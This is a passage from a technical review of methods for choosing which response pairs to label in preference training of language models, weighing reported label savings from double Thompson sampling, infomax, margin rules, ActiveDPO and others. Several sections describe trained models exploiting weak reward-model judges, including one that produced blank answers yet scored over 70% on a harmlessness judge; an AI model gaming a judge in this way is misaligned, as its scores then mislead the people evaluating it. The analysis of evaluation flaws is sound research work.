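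A more basic objection is that ranking every pair correctly may not be worth the labels it takes. If the true reward difference is 0.01, raters prefer the better response 50.25% of the time. Identifying the better response with 95% confidence from that pair's labels alone would take over 100,000 labels. A reward model that ranked the pair correctly would agree with only half a percentage point more of those labels than one that ranked it wrongly. Near-ties are worth labelling when they also improve predictions on other pairs, which depends partly on how much the features of the two responses differ.

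In Zhao and Jun's synthetic test, a rule that ignores that question by always labelling the closest tie did much worse than every other method, including random choice. The test had 60 pairs with clear preferences in varied directions and 40 near-ties that differed mainly along one shared direction, and the rule did badly because most of its labels went to that shared direction. Zhao and Jun's round-based algorithm determined the preferred response for the most pairs after about 10,000 labels and again after 20,000. But that is at least 100 labels per pair, far more than a language-model project would collect. The test's measure was also the number of pairs whose intervals excluded zero, which is what the algorithm is designed to increase.

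The test on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons is closer to practice. The dataset already contained people's choices. Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward layer on frozen embeddings from a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, selecting 50 pairs at a time and averaging the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule was consistently more accurate on held-out pairs than random choice and four other rules, though the paper again gives curves rather than a label saving. The determinant design did well early on but then improved little. Choosing the closest ties improved slowly at first but later nearly matched the greedy rule, and on Nectar, another preference dataset, it did match it.

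Zhao and Jun say the determinant design stalls late because it doesn't use the labels it collects. But their formula for it includes p(1 − p) computed from the current weights, which depend on the labels. The stall could instead come from the design's goal. Once the reward model ranks most pairs correctly, labels that improve the scale of its weights no longer raise its accuracy.

The greedy rule's advantage was less certain when the reward models chose among responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, each model picked the best of eight responses, and two larger public reward models scored the picks. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives on average at each of three label budgets. Its lead over the determinant design was one of its smaller leads, and some of the confidence intervals in the comparison included zero.

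## Double Thompson sampling with a simulated rater

The tenfold cut in labels comes from an experiment in which Dwaracherla and colleagues used a reward model instead of human raters and applied each selection rule to newly generated responses. The best rule was double Thompson sampling, which randomly draws two ensemble members and compares the responses they score highest. Unlike the random baseline, which takes two responses, it chooses from 100 and uses both the predicted rewards and the uncertainty about them.

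### One round of 32 labels

The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset. Each round had four steps:

1. Draw 32 prompts at random.
2. Have Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each prompt, and let the selection rule pick two. The passive arm, which is the random baseline, simply takes two different samples from Gemini Nano.
3. Send the 32 pairs to the simulated rater.
4. Add the labels to a buffer that holds the latest 3,200, and train the reward model on random batches from it.

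The researchers made the simulated rater by fine-tuning Gemini Pro, a much larger model than Gemini Nano, on human comparisons. Its ranking matches the human's in 75.5% of held-out helpfulness comparisons. To label a pair, it converts its rewards for the two responses into a Bradley–Terry probability and samples the winner from that probability, which is why its labels are so often inconsistent.

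The researchers measured the win rate of each reward model's best-of-100 picks on 2,048 new prompts. They averaged the simulated rater's preference probabilities instead of drawing a winner each time, which removes some noise. They also averaged each learning curve over five random seeds.

### The tenfold saving and what it leaves out

Double Thompson sampling took about 3,000 labels to match the win rate that the passive arm reached with 30,000, or roughly 94 rounds instead of 940. It used more computing per label because it generated 100 responses for each prompt, for a total of 300,000 responses compared with 60,000 for the passive arm. With paid raters, the savings on labels would usually justify the extra computing.

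But the small buffer may have inflated the saving. At about 3,000 labels, double Thompson sampling could still train on all its labels, whereas the passive arm had discarded almost nine-tenths of its labels by the time it reached 30,000. The discarded labels had already influenced the reward model's weights, but a project that paid for 30,000 labels would normally train on all of them together. If that would have raised the passive arm's curve, the true saving is less than tenfold. Dwaracherla and colleagues don't report tuning the buffer size.

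The saving also leaves out the labels needed for tuning. The researchers could try several learning rates, penalty strengths and numbers of training steps because simulated labels take no human effort. With human raters, trying ten settings at 3,000 labels each would take 30,000 labels, more than the 27,000 saved.

### Using rewards without uncertainty

The win rate depends on ranking the top few of 100 responses correctly, but fewer than 1% of random pairs consist of two responses from the top ten.

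Boltzmann selection sends more of the labels to high-scoring responses, using a single reward model and no estimate of uncertainty. It gives each response a probability proportional to

exp(r / τ),

where r is the predicted reward and τ is a setting called the temperature. It then draws two different responses with those probabilities.

In the jumper example, one ensemble member gave rewards of 2 to cold water, 1.5 to vinegar, −1 to the hot wash and −4 to bleach. At a temperature of 1, Boltzmann selection using these rewards compares cold water with vinegar about 90% of the time. At 0.1 it almost always picks that pair, and at 100 it picks each of the six possible pairs about equally often.

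Dwaracherla and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.0001 to 1,000 for Boltzmann selection. Low temperatures worked best, and very high ones, which make the selection nearly random, did about as well as the passive arm. Picking two of 100 responses at random is equivalent to taking two samples from the language model, so generating 100 has no benefit by itself. Boltzmann selection's advantage over the passive arm must come from using the predicted rewards.

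Part of that advantage probably comes from correcting overrated responses. Suppose the reward model scores long answers too highly. A long, poor answer then ranks at the top of the 100, Boltzmann selection sends it to the rater, and the label lowers its reward. The passive arm would include that answer only by chance, although the same mistake would lower its test score on every prompt where a long, poor answer ranked first.

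The researchers also tried a variant of Boltzmann selection that always takes the top-scoring response and samples only the second one by temperature. It did no better than the ordinary version. The two versions cover a wide range of rules, from comparing the top two responses to comparing the top one with a random one, so the best Boltzmann result is a reasonable estimate of what selection can achieve with a single reward model.

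### What uncertainty adds

Double Thompson sampling did much better than the best Boltzmann setting. Both rules favour responses with high predicted rewards, but low-temperature Boltzmann selection keeps comparing the two responses that a single model scores highest, even when it is already clear which is better, while double Thompson sampling tries to pair responses that different ensemble members score highest.

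Boltzmann selection used one small head and double Thompson sampling used ten, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of which pairs were labeled. Averaging several reward models can improve the choice of the best response even with the same labels, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with summaries. None of the four arms applied Boltzmann selection to the ensemble's mean reward, which would have separated the two effects.

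Averaging probably isn't the main cause, because after 40,000 labels the single head and the ensemble predicted individual labels about equally well. The ensemble was much better at predicting several labels together when the same pairs came up repeatedly.

On the Welsh tax question, for example, a single model that predicts 0.5 gives the first response a 25% chance of winning twice in a row, while the four-member ensemble gives it 41%. Better joint predictions therefore suggest that the disagreement among the ensemble's members was informative.

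Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, came closer to isolating the effect of pair selection. They trained the same kind of ensemble on passively drawn pairs and on actively chosen ones. In both cases they also trained the language model on the labels and used the ensemble to pick the best of several responses. The version with active selection had a higher win rate, and averaging over the ensemble can't explain the difference because both versions did it.

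Dwaracherla and colleagues saw little improvement from ensembles with more than ten heads. They illustrate the role of uncertainty with a single test prompt, on which the simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. The ensemble trained with double Thompson sampling sometimes ranked the two responses wrongly, but its confidence interval always included the right order, and it ended up correct, while the single model trained with Boltzmann selection ended up wrong. The example shows what the mechanism would look like, but the researchers chose the prompt, and an error matters little when the rater's preference is this close to even.

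### Infomax starts faster and finishes lower

Infomax used an ensemble of the same design but selected the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference. It did very well in the early rounds, then fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Both rules use uncertainty, so they differ mostly in which uncertainty they are meant to reduce.

Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that the cause is the labels infomax uses on poor responses. These labels should do less harm at the start, when comparing two poor answers can still teach the reward model something general. Later, most of the errors that affect the win rate are among the best responses, which infomax does not prioritize.

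The error in the printed infomax formula could also have held the rule back, if the code contained it too.

Liu and colleagues found a different order when they used the labels to train the language model itself. They started with a model of one billion parameters that summarises Reddit posts, used a public reward model as the rater, and updated the language model with DPO as labels arrived. They compared three selection rules:

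- Double Thompson sampling.
- Choosing the pair whose reward difference varies most across the ensemble.
- A mixed rule that picks the first response by a Thompson draw, then picks the response whose comparison with it is most uncertain.

The mixed rule improved the language model fastest, followed by pure uncertainty, and double Thompson sampling was slowest. Double Thompson sampling came first only on the quality of the responses it showed the rater during learning. That quality would matter if the raters were customers using the product, but a paid rater can read a bad answer without much harm.

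Liu and colleagues suggest that double Thompson sampling gives DPO a weaker training signal because it compares responses of similarly high quality. This can't have affected Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, where the language model never changed. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The large saving in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment is therefore evidence for using double Thompson sampling to pick the best of many responses from a fixed language model, but much weaker evidence for using it to collect DPO data.

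A fixed language model also limits final performance. All the curves in the 2024 experiment appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. Liu and colleagues tested a similar arrangement and found that it stopped improving once the reward model had converged, because the reward model could select only from responses the fixed language model could write.

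### The same model as rater and judge

In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, the model that labelled the pairs also judged the final responses. All the selection rules were trained on labels from this same rater, so this doesn't automatically favour any of them. But a rule that learns the rater's preferences faster also learns its mistakes faster, and the judge then rewards those mistakes.

For example, suppose the simulated rater slightly overvalues confident answers. A reward model that learns this bias will pick confident answers more often and raise its win rate, although people would not like the answers any better. Picking the best of 100 responses makes the problem worse, because it favours responses with unusually high rewards, some of which are high only because the rater overvalues them. The simulated rater disagrees with the human label on about a quarter of held-out comparisons.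 Some of those disagreements reflect inconsistency among people, but others are presumably errors of this kind.

The simulated rater is also easier to learn from than people are. Its reward function is fixed, whereas people get tired and can change their standards halfway through a project. Its noise exactly follows the Bradley–Terry model, the same model the learner uses. Dwaracherla and colleagues made the simulated rater much larger than the learner so that its choices would be hard to model, but the extra size doesn't make its labels vary the way people's do.

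Changing the simulated rater can change which methods beat passive choice. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reward model they used as a rater with GPT-4o-mini, prompted to choose the better response, their own method still learned fastest and finished highest. A rule based on DPO's implied rewards, which had matched or beaten passive choice with the first rater, started well but finished below passive choice. The learning curves were also more variable.

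Another check is to evaluate the trained language models with a judge other than the rater that supplied the labels. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) scored models both with the reward model that had supplied the labels and with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a different language model judges the answers. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rates, adjusted for answer length. The passive results come from single runs, and the others are averages over three runs.

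| Language model | Method | Labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Passive, trained online with DPO | 64,000 | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Liu and colleagues' method | 45,300 | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AERO | 31,500 | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Passive, trained online with DPO | 64,000 | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Liu and colleagues' method | 45,300 | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AERO | 27,300 | 11.7% |

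The active methods still beat the passive method when the outside judge evaluated them, so they had learned more than the labelling model's quirks. But the lead isn't due to selection alone, because both active methods also train the language model on extra pairs labelled by their own ensembles, and the passive method doesn't.

Unlike Dwaracherla and colleagues' method, AERO also selects prompts. It sends a prompt to the rater only if the ensemble members disagree strongly about which response is best, and the ensemble labels the rest. To test this, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the rater at random. Across three runs, the random version had a lower average win rate at every label count they compared. The original reward model judged this test, though, and always gave the same label to the same pair. People are less consistent, so the result may not fully apply to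 them.

### Fewer than 20,000 labels against 200,000

In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom had worked on the 2024 experiment, reported another saving of more than tenfold in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched the win rate that conventional training reached with 200,000.

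The rater was again simulated, this time by a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. That reward model also determined how often the trained language model's answer beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, a much broader range than in 2024.

For each prompt, the current language model writes 16 responses, and the rater compares the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference across 100 ensemble members. This method is infomax with the correct Bradley–Terry formula, not double Thompson sampling. The paper doesn't compare the two, so it is unclear whether infomax would still have performed worse.

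Asghari and colleagues compared four training procedures:

| Procedure | Model that writes the responses | Choice of pair | Updates to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two random samples | After all labels |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | Two random samples | Every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current model | Two at random from 16 | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current model | Highest variance among 16 | Every 64 labels |

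The more-than-tenfold figure comes from comparing the information-directed procedure with the offline one, so it combines the effect of choosing pairs with the effect of frequent updates. It does not measure how many labels are saved by choosing pairs rather than picking them at random within the same training procedure.

### How much comes from choosing pairs

The comparison between the online and information-directed procedures isolates the effect of pair selection fairly well. Both generate 16 responses per prompt and update the language model equally often. The ensemble only chooses which pairs to label, while a separate reward model, which uses no uncertainty estimate, trains the language model. That reward model has a slightly larger head in the information-directed procedure, but Asghari and colleagues found that a head of that size did not help the other procedures.

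The information-directed procedure did best, so choosing pairs helped. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review of the paper, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, describes periodic and online training as helpful but not enough to close the gap. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates but do not state how many labels selection saves over the online procedure.

The part of the gain due to selection could be large or small. If online training with random pairs needed 60,000 labels to match the offline result at 200,000, selection would reduce that to 20,000, a saving of 67%. If online training needed only 25,000, selection would save 20%. Both cases are consistent with a tenfold gain overall. A team that already trains online should expect only the saving from selection.

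Online training improves on offline training partly because the rater compares responses from the current language model, which keeps the labels relevant as the model improves. This changes which pairs get labelled even without an acquisition function. After each batch of labels, the online procedure also uses its reward model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses and trains the language model on them, including responses to prompts that the rater hasn't seen. The offline procedure trains on random pairs, so the timing of the updates doesn't explain the whole gap between the two procedures.

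Asghari and colleagues tested two parts of the online procedure separately. When they removed the reward model and trained the language model directly on the labels, it performed somewhat better than with offline training but much worse than with their full online procedure.

The other part is what they call an affirmative nudge, a small positive number added to the training signal of both responses. Without the nudge, the signal for a response is p − 1/2, where p is the reward model's probability that the response beats its partner. If p is 0.7 for one response and 0.3 for the other, the signals are 0.2 and −0.2. With an invented nudge of 0.05, they become 0.25 and −0.15, so training raises the better response more strongly than it lowers the worse one.

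Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed during training. Stopping earlier or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a lower win rate. The nudge therefore accounts for part of the gain over offline training, but it can't explain why the information-directed procedure did better than the online one, since both use it.

The uncertainty model's contribution is harder to separate because the model is used only to choose pairs. The 2026 experiment doesn't show whether selection needs an uncertainty estimate, because none of the four procedures chooses pairs using predicted rewards alone, as Boltzmann selection does.

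Some of the benefit may come from avoiding pairs of near-duplicate responses. In one example, the task is to classify a comment about water as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair contains the answers "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and a label comparing them would give the reward model almost no information. The highest-variance pair compares "positive" with "Neutral". Picking two of the 16 responses at random could easily produce a pair like the first.

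Asghari and colleagues selected these examples before the ensemble had trained on any labels. At that point, its members' predictions differ most for responses that the network represents very differently, so the rule mainly selects for variety. Choosing the two least similar responses might give some of the same benefit without an ensemble, at least early in training, but the paper doesn't test this.

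### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method with one million labels would match offline training with one billion. They did not run either experiment. The 1,000-fold gain comes from fitting a curve to each procedure's win rates and extending both:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b).

Here w is the win rate after n labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each procedure. The win rate is 50% when n equals a. The larger b is, the fewer labels it takes to raise the win rate further.

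The gain can keep growing only if the two procedures have different values of b. When the efficient method goes from 20,000 labels to one million, its label count grows by a factor of 50. For the gain to rise from 10 to 1,000 over that range, offline training's label count must grow by a factor of 5,000 to make the same progress. The efficient method's b must therefore be about 2.2 times offline training's (ln 5,000 divided by ln 50).

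Suppose b is 0.1 for offline training, a value invented for illustration. Halving the share of comparisons it loses would then take about 1,000 times as many labels. The efficient method, with a b of about 0.22, would need 24 times as many.

The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. If the ratio were 1.8 instead of 2.2, the gain at one million labels would be about 230-fold. At 2.5, it would be about 3,500-fold. If b were the same for both, the gain would stay at tenfold. The projection also extends the offline curve far beyond the data, to one billion labels, which is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment.

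The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100%, which is unlikely for this measure. When both models give the same correct answer to a question about sentiment, the judge gives each a 50% chance of winning, no matter how many labels the trained model has learned from. If that happened on 10% of prompts, the win rate could not exceed 95%. Both curves would flatten near that ceiling, and the fitted formula would give label counts for win rates that neither method could reach.

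## Entropy and margin selection in DPO

DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so a project that trains with it has no ensemble unless it adds one. Some selection rules need neither a reward model nor an ensemble, because they score pairs using the language model being trained. Experimental results conflict on whether these rules beat random choice, and on whether to label the highest-scoring pairs or the lowest.

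### The implicit reward margin

The reward that DPO implies for a response, or its implicit reward, measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. The implicit reward margin of a pair is the absolute difference between its two implicit rewards:

margin = β × | log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B)) |.

Suppose the starting model gave the cold-water answer to the jumper question a log-probability of −40 and the hot-wash answer −42, and training has moved them to −37 and −47. With β at 0.2, the implicit rewards are 0.6 and −1.0. The margin is therefore 1.6, which means the model predicts an 83% chance that a rater prefers the cold-water answer.

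Before training, π equals π₀, so every implicit reward and every margin is zero. A margin rule therefore can't rank the first batch unless the model has already had some preference training.

The margin also comes from a single model, so it can't tell the wedding toasts from the Welsh tax question.

### High-entropy prompts, then large margins

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, combined the margin with a second score, the entropy of the language model's responses to a prompt. This is a different quantity from the predictive entropy defined earlier, which measures uncertainty about which response a rater will pick. Here, the entropy is high when the model could write many different responses and low when it nearly always writes the same one. They estimated it from eight sampled responses:

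entropy ≈ −(1/8) × Σ log π(response).

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so this estimate tends to be higher for prompts that call for long answers.

On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the full rule worked like this:

1. Draw 8,192 posts at random and estimate the entropy of each.
2. Keep the 2,048 with the highest entropy, and have the current model write two summaries of each.
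3. Send the 128 pairs with the largest margins for labelling.
4. Go back to the starting model, train it on all the labels collected so far, and repeat.

The other task was to complete film reviews so that they sounded positive. The language models were versions of GPT-2 and Pythia with about 800 million parameters each. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results on 1,024 test prompts. Muldrew and colleagues chose GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 because it gave the same label twice to more than 90% of 50 sampled pairs, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5.

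The table gives average win rates over nine runs, against the starting model's output for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
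| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

On film reviews, the combined rule with 512 labels beat random choice with 768, a saving of at least a third. On Reddit, the margin rule reached 56% with 256 labels, while random choice needed 512. That would be a saving of half, but the estimate is very uncertain because random choice gained only one point between those two budgets and the standard errors are about one point.

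Selecting by entropy alone gave little improvement. The combined rule outperformed the margin rule on the larger film-review budgets but not consistently on Reddit, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin rule by itself. No rule had a clear advantage in the first batch of 128 labels, as expected when the margins are all zero.

### Why label a pair the model is sure about?

Unlike labelling the most uncertain pairs, the margin rule selects the pairs whose ranking the model is most confident about. Muldrew and colleagues argue that these pairs are valuable when the model's ranking is wrong, because DPO weights each pair's update by the probability the model gave to the losing response being preferred.

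The average weight depends on how often the model is wrong. Let p be the probability it gives to the response it favours, and q the chance that the rater prefers the other one. Then

average weight = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

If the model's 90% predictions are well calibrated, q is 0.1 and the average weight is 0.18, whereas a pair with a margin of zero always has a weight of 0.5. Confident predictions have an average weight above 0.5 only if the model is wrong on more than half of them. Muldrew and colleagues' histograms show that the rule found many confident errors, but it also selects pairs on which the model is confidently right.

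The restart in step 4 weakens the argument further because it resets every margin to zero, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5 whatever its margin was at selection. The selected labels could still stop the model from relearning the same mistake. In a smaller test on film reviews, Muldrew and colleagues skipped the restart and took one training step per batch. The margin rule again beat random choice over three runs.

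Contrast between the responses could also account for the gain. The size of an update depends on the weight and on how much the gradients for the two responses differ. A positive and a negative review have a larger margin than two lukewarm ones, and comparing them teaches the model more about what the rater wants. The Fisher-information designs likewise give almost no value to a near-tie between almost identical responses. Nobody has separated this effect from the correction of confident errors in Muldrew and colleagues' data.

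### Small margins did better on a model with earlier preference training

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite ordering. Selecting small-margin pairs generally worked better than selecting at random, which worked better than selecting large-margin pairs.

They first trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 10,000 existing comparisons from UltraFeedback, so the margins were informative from the first selected batch. The model then wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. PairRM, a public preference model, supplied the labels, and both PairRM and GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.

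Eight responses to a prompt make 28 possible pairs. One set of tests chose the pair with the smallest or largest margin for each prompt and used the first two responses as the random baseline. Another set took random pairs and used their margins to choose which prompts to label. Selecting small margins performed best in both sets.

The tests across prompts also suggest that some labels make the model worse. When Yang and colleagues trained on all 20,000 pairs, the win rate was lower than with only the 15,000 smallest-margin pairs, but higher than with only the 15,000 largest-margin pairs. They suspect that large-margin pairs make the model overfit to preferences it already has.

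The model's accuracy on the selected pairs fits the weight formula. Its implicit rewards agreed with PairRM on 61% to 63% of the large-margin pairs and 54% to 55% of the small-margin pairs. The model was therefore overconfident, but it was wrong on fewer than 40% of the large-margin pairs. Confident predictions would have larger average weights than ties only if more than 50% of them were wrong.

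In a longer test with three rounds of 5,000 labels, selecting pairs with small margins both within and across prompts kept improving the model. With random selection, the model improved moderately at first, then its win rate dropped. Dividing the implicit rewards by response length, to stop long responses from dominating the ranking, did not help. Yang and colleagues also found that using more of the labels in early rounds led to a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than using more in late rounds (13.5% versus 12.1%), and worked about as well as an even split.

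The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Muldrew and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | About 800 million parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Preference training before selection | None | DPO on 10,000 comparisons |
| Labels selected | Up to 768 | Thousands, up to 20,000 |
| Responses per prompt when ranking margins | 2 | 8 |
| Prompts | One narrow task at a time | General instructions |
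| Rater | GPT-4 | PairRM |

Yang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the stage of training. Muldrew and colleagues began with no preference labels and collected very few. A model that has barely learned the rater's preferences makes more confident mistakes, which labeling large-margin pairs can correct. After thousands of labels, the model ranks most large-margin pairs correctly, so labeling them corrects little.

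The choice of rater may also matter. GPT-4 was very consistent, so a label that contradicted a large margin usually meant the model was wrong. Human raters are less consistent, so more of these contradictions would be rating mistakes. Training on such a mistake moves the model far in the wrong direction, because the weight is close to 1. Small margins have the reverse problem with human raters, since many near-ties will be pairs like the wedding toasts. Neither experiment used human labels during selection.

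### Random choice against the two-stage rule

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested the two-stage rule more widely, keeping high-entropy prompts and then the pairs with the largest margins. They used four newer language models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained them for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. They first trained each model on examples of good responses, then ran 625 steps of DPO on its own newly written responses. The number of labelled pairs was the same for random choice and the selection rule.

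Oh and colleagues also varied the judge, which both labelled the pairs and scored the trained model against its starting version. They included DeBERTa, a small, older reward model, because it is easy to exploit. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a stronger reward model with eight billion parameters, and Beaver is a reward model for safety. The other judges were three sizes of GPT-5.

The results cover 27 combinations of task, judge and language model, with three runs of each method per combination. The table counts the combinations in which each method had the higher average win rate.

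| Task | Combinations | Random higher | Selection higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Instruction following | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The results from the GPT-5 judges are clearer, because random choice won all six of their combinations. The gap was widest on harmlessness with Qwen3-1.7B, where random choice reached a win rate of 85% and selection reached 66%. On instruction following with Qwen2.5-7B, random choice reached between 53% and 58%, depending on the size of the judge, while selection reached between 49% and 52%. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the starting model, so training on the selected pairs barely improved that model.

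Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models need so little steering, and write such informative responses, that any reasonable sample of pairs will do. That would explain a tie between selected and random pairs, but not why selection did worse with the GPT-5 judges, where random pairs from the same model produced a real improvement and selected pairs didn't.

A simpler explanation is that Oh and colleagues chose pairs with large margins, which Yang and colleagues had already found to do worse than random choice on a modern model. If so, the two studies agree. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated only one selection rule. Running the smallest-margin rule with the same models and judges would test this explanation.

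### Collapse on Gemma-2B

Oh and colleagues also checked whether training damaged the models' general abilities by measuring the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. With the Beaver judge on harmlessness, Gemma-2B's accuracy changed by −9.55 points (standard deviation 15.90) under random choice and by +0.06 (0.36) under selection. With the DeBERTa judge on the same task, it changed by −12.35 points under random choice and −0.39 under selection.

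But each figure summarises three runs. A mean of −9.55 with a standard deviation of 15.90 is consistent with one run that lost about 28 points and two that hardly changed. If so, the evidence for a protective effect is one collapse in three runs compared with none in the other three.

Collapses also happened under selection. When DeBERTa judged instruction following, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points under selection and gained 1.1 under random choice. With Skywork on the same task, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average under both methods. A standard deviation above ten points in the benchmark change suggests that at least one run collapsed. Of the 27 combinations, six exceeded that level under random choice and three did under selection. Selection may make training a little more stable, but with so few runs the difference could easily be due to chance.

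The collapses also make some win rates hard to interpret. In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, responses averaged 206 characters at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were blank. The trained model's win rate under Beaver was still above 70%, presumably because a blank answer can't be harmful. A higher win rate from a weak judge is therefore poor evidence that a selection rule works.

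### The 20.2-fold overhead

One cycle of generating responses, choosing pairs and updating the model also took 20.2 times as long with the two-stage rule as with random choice (180.93 seconds versus 8.95 seconds, both on an Nvidia H200 processor). Most of the extra time went to generating and scoring candidates that were never labeled.

The importance of this overhead depends on who supplies the labels. If a reward model supplies them in a fraction of a second, as in the tests by Oh and colleagues, a project could use the extra three minutes to collect many more random labels, which is a strong argument against selection. If people supply them at five minutes each, as Gleave and Irving assumed, a batch of 64 takes more than five hours of work and the extra three minutes are trivial.

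The paper tests models of up to seven billion parameters and leaves open what would happen at 70 billion or more.

### ActiveDPO replaces the margin with a gradient

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, report that selection does beat random choice in DPO, but their rule doesn't use the margin. It asks how differently the two responses would change the model's parameters. For each pair, let g be the gradient of the first response's implicit reward minus the gradient of the second's. The score is

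√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g),

where V adds up the outer products ggᵀ of the pairs already chosen, plus a small constant on the diagonal. A pair scores highly if it would push the parameters in a direction that earlier labels have not covered.

Suppose there are two parameters, the constant is 1, and the project has already labelled four pairs, each with a gradient difference of (1, 0). V then has 5 and 1 on its diagonal. Another pair with (1, 0) scores √(1/5), or 0.45, and a pair with (0, 1) scores 1. The method updates V after every pick, so near-copies of a chosen pair score lower within a batch as well as between batches. The method is close to a determinant design, but it leaves out how predictable the label is and uses gradients from the language model instead of frozen features.

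A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Lin and colleagues therefore compute it only for a small set of added weights and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude so that response length doesn't drive the choice. The theory behind the score assumes a very wide, fully connected network, and they acknowledge that nobody has proved the full result for transformers, which language models use.

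In each round, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 3,000 pairs, and the rule chose 50 to label. The tests used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and on WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers. The baselines were random selection, the two-stage rule from Muldrew and colleagues, and a rule that assumes reward is a linear function of known features.

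ActiveDPO generally produced responses with higher rewards than all three baselines, though in one comparison the methods finished about level. The paper plots these results but doesn't state an effect size or a label saving. The two-stage rule did well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random choice on Llama-2-7B, which is more evidence that large margins are unreliable.

Lin and colleagues describe the two-stage rule as strong in the first round on Llama-2 and weak later. Like Yang and colleagues, they attribute this to the model's early mistakes. But their training begins at the reference model, where every margin is zero, so the rule's first-round success must have come from the entropy step or from chance. It isn't evidence that large margins help early on.

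The choice of judge is a bigger concern, because one public reward model per task both labelled the pairs and scored the final responses, on only 100 prompts. For WebGPT, it was the same version of DeBERTa that Oh and colleagues used as their weak judge, under which a model's win rate could rise above 90% while its benchmark accuracy fell. Lin and colleagues collected far fewer labels, which leaves less opportunity to exploit the judge, but they don't report a benchmark check that would rule out such exploitation.

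In another experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different examples, then trained each copy separately on each of three sets of preference pairs. One set gave the best win rate for one copy and the worst for the other. If the most useful pairs depend this much on the model, labels selected for one model may be less useful when the project moves to its successor.

### How much of CoAct's gain comes from selection

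*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics and physics problems with checkable answers and reports larger improvements. The language model writes eight solutions to each problem. The method pairs a solution that reaches the most common final answer with one that reaches the least common, and assumes that the first is better.

In each of four rounds, GPT-5 checked 300 of these pairs with access to the correct answers. Half were the pairs on which the eight solutions agreed least. The other half had high agreement but came from problems unlike those GPT-5 had already confirmed. CoAct included these because a model can make the same mistake in all eight solutions. It then trained on the checked pairs, the remaining pairs with high agreement, and new problems the model had written. For Llama 3 8B, this came to 865 to 1,421 pairs per round, while the competing methods trained on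 only their 300 labeled pairs.

An ablation removed the self-labelled pairs and the new problems, leaving only the choice of which 300 pairs to check. The table shows accuracy after four rounds on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics (WebInstruct).

| Test | Before training | Random, 300 per round | CoAct's selection alone | Full CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
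| GSM8K | 23.5% | 34.6% | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| MATH | 4.6% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WebInstruct | 7.7% | 9.6% | 13.5% | 16.0% |

Selection accounts for 1.8 points of the nine-point lead on GSM8K and none of the lead on MATH. The 1.8 points are about one standard error of the difference, if the two models' errors are independent. On WebInstruct, selection accounts for 3.9 points, more than half of the lead, but the test has only 156 problems, so this is a difference of about six problems.

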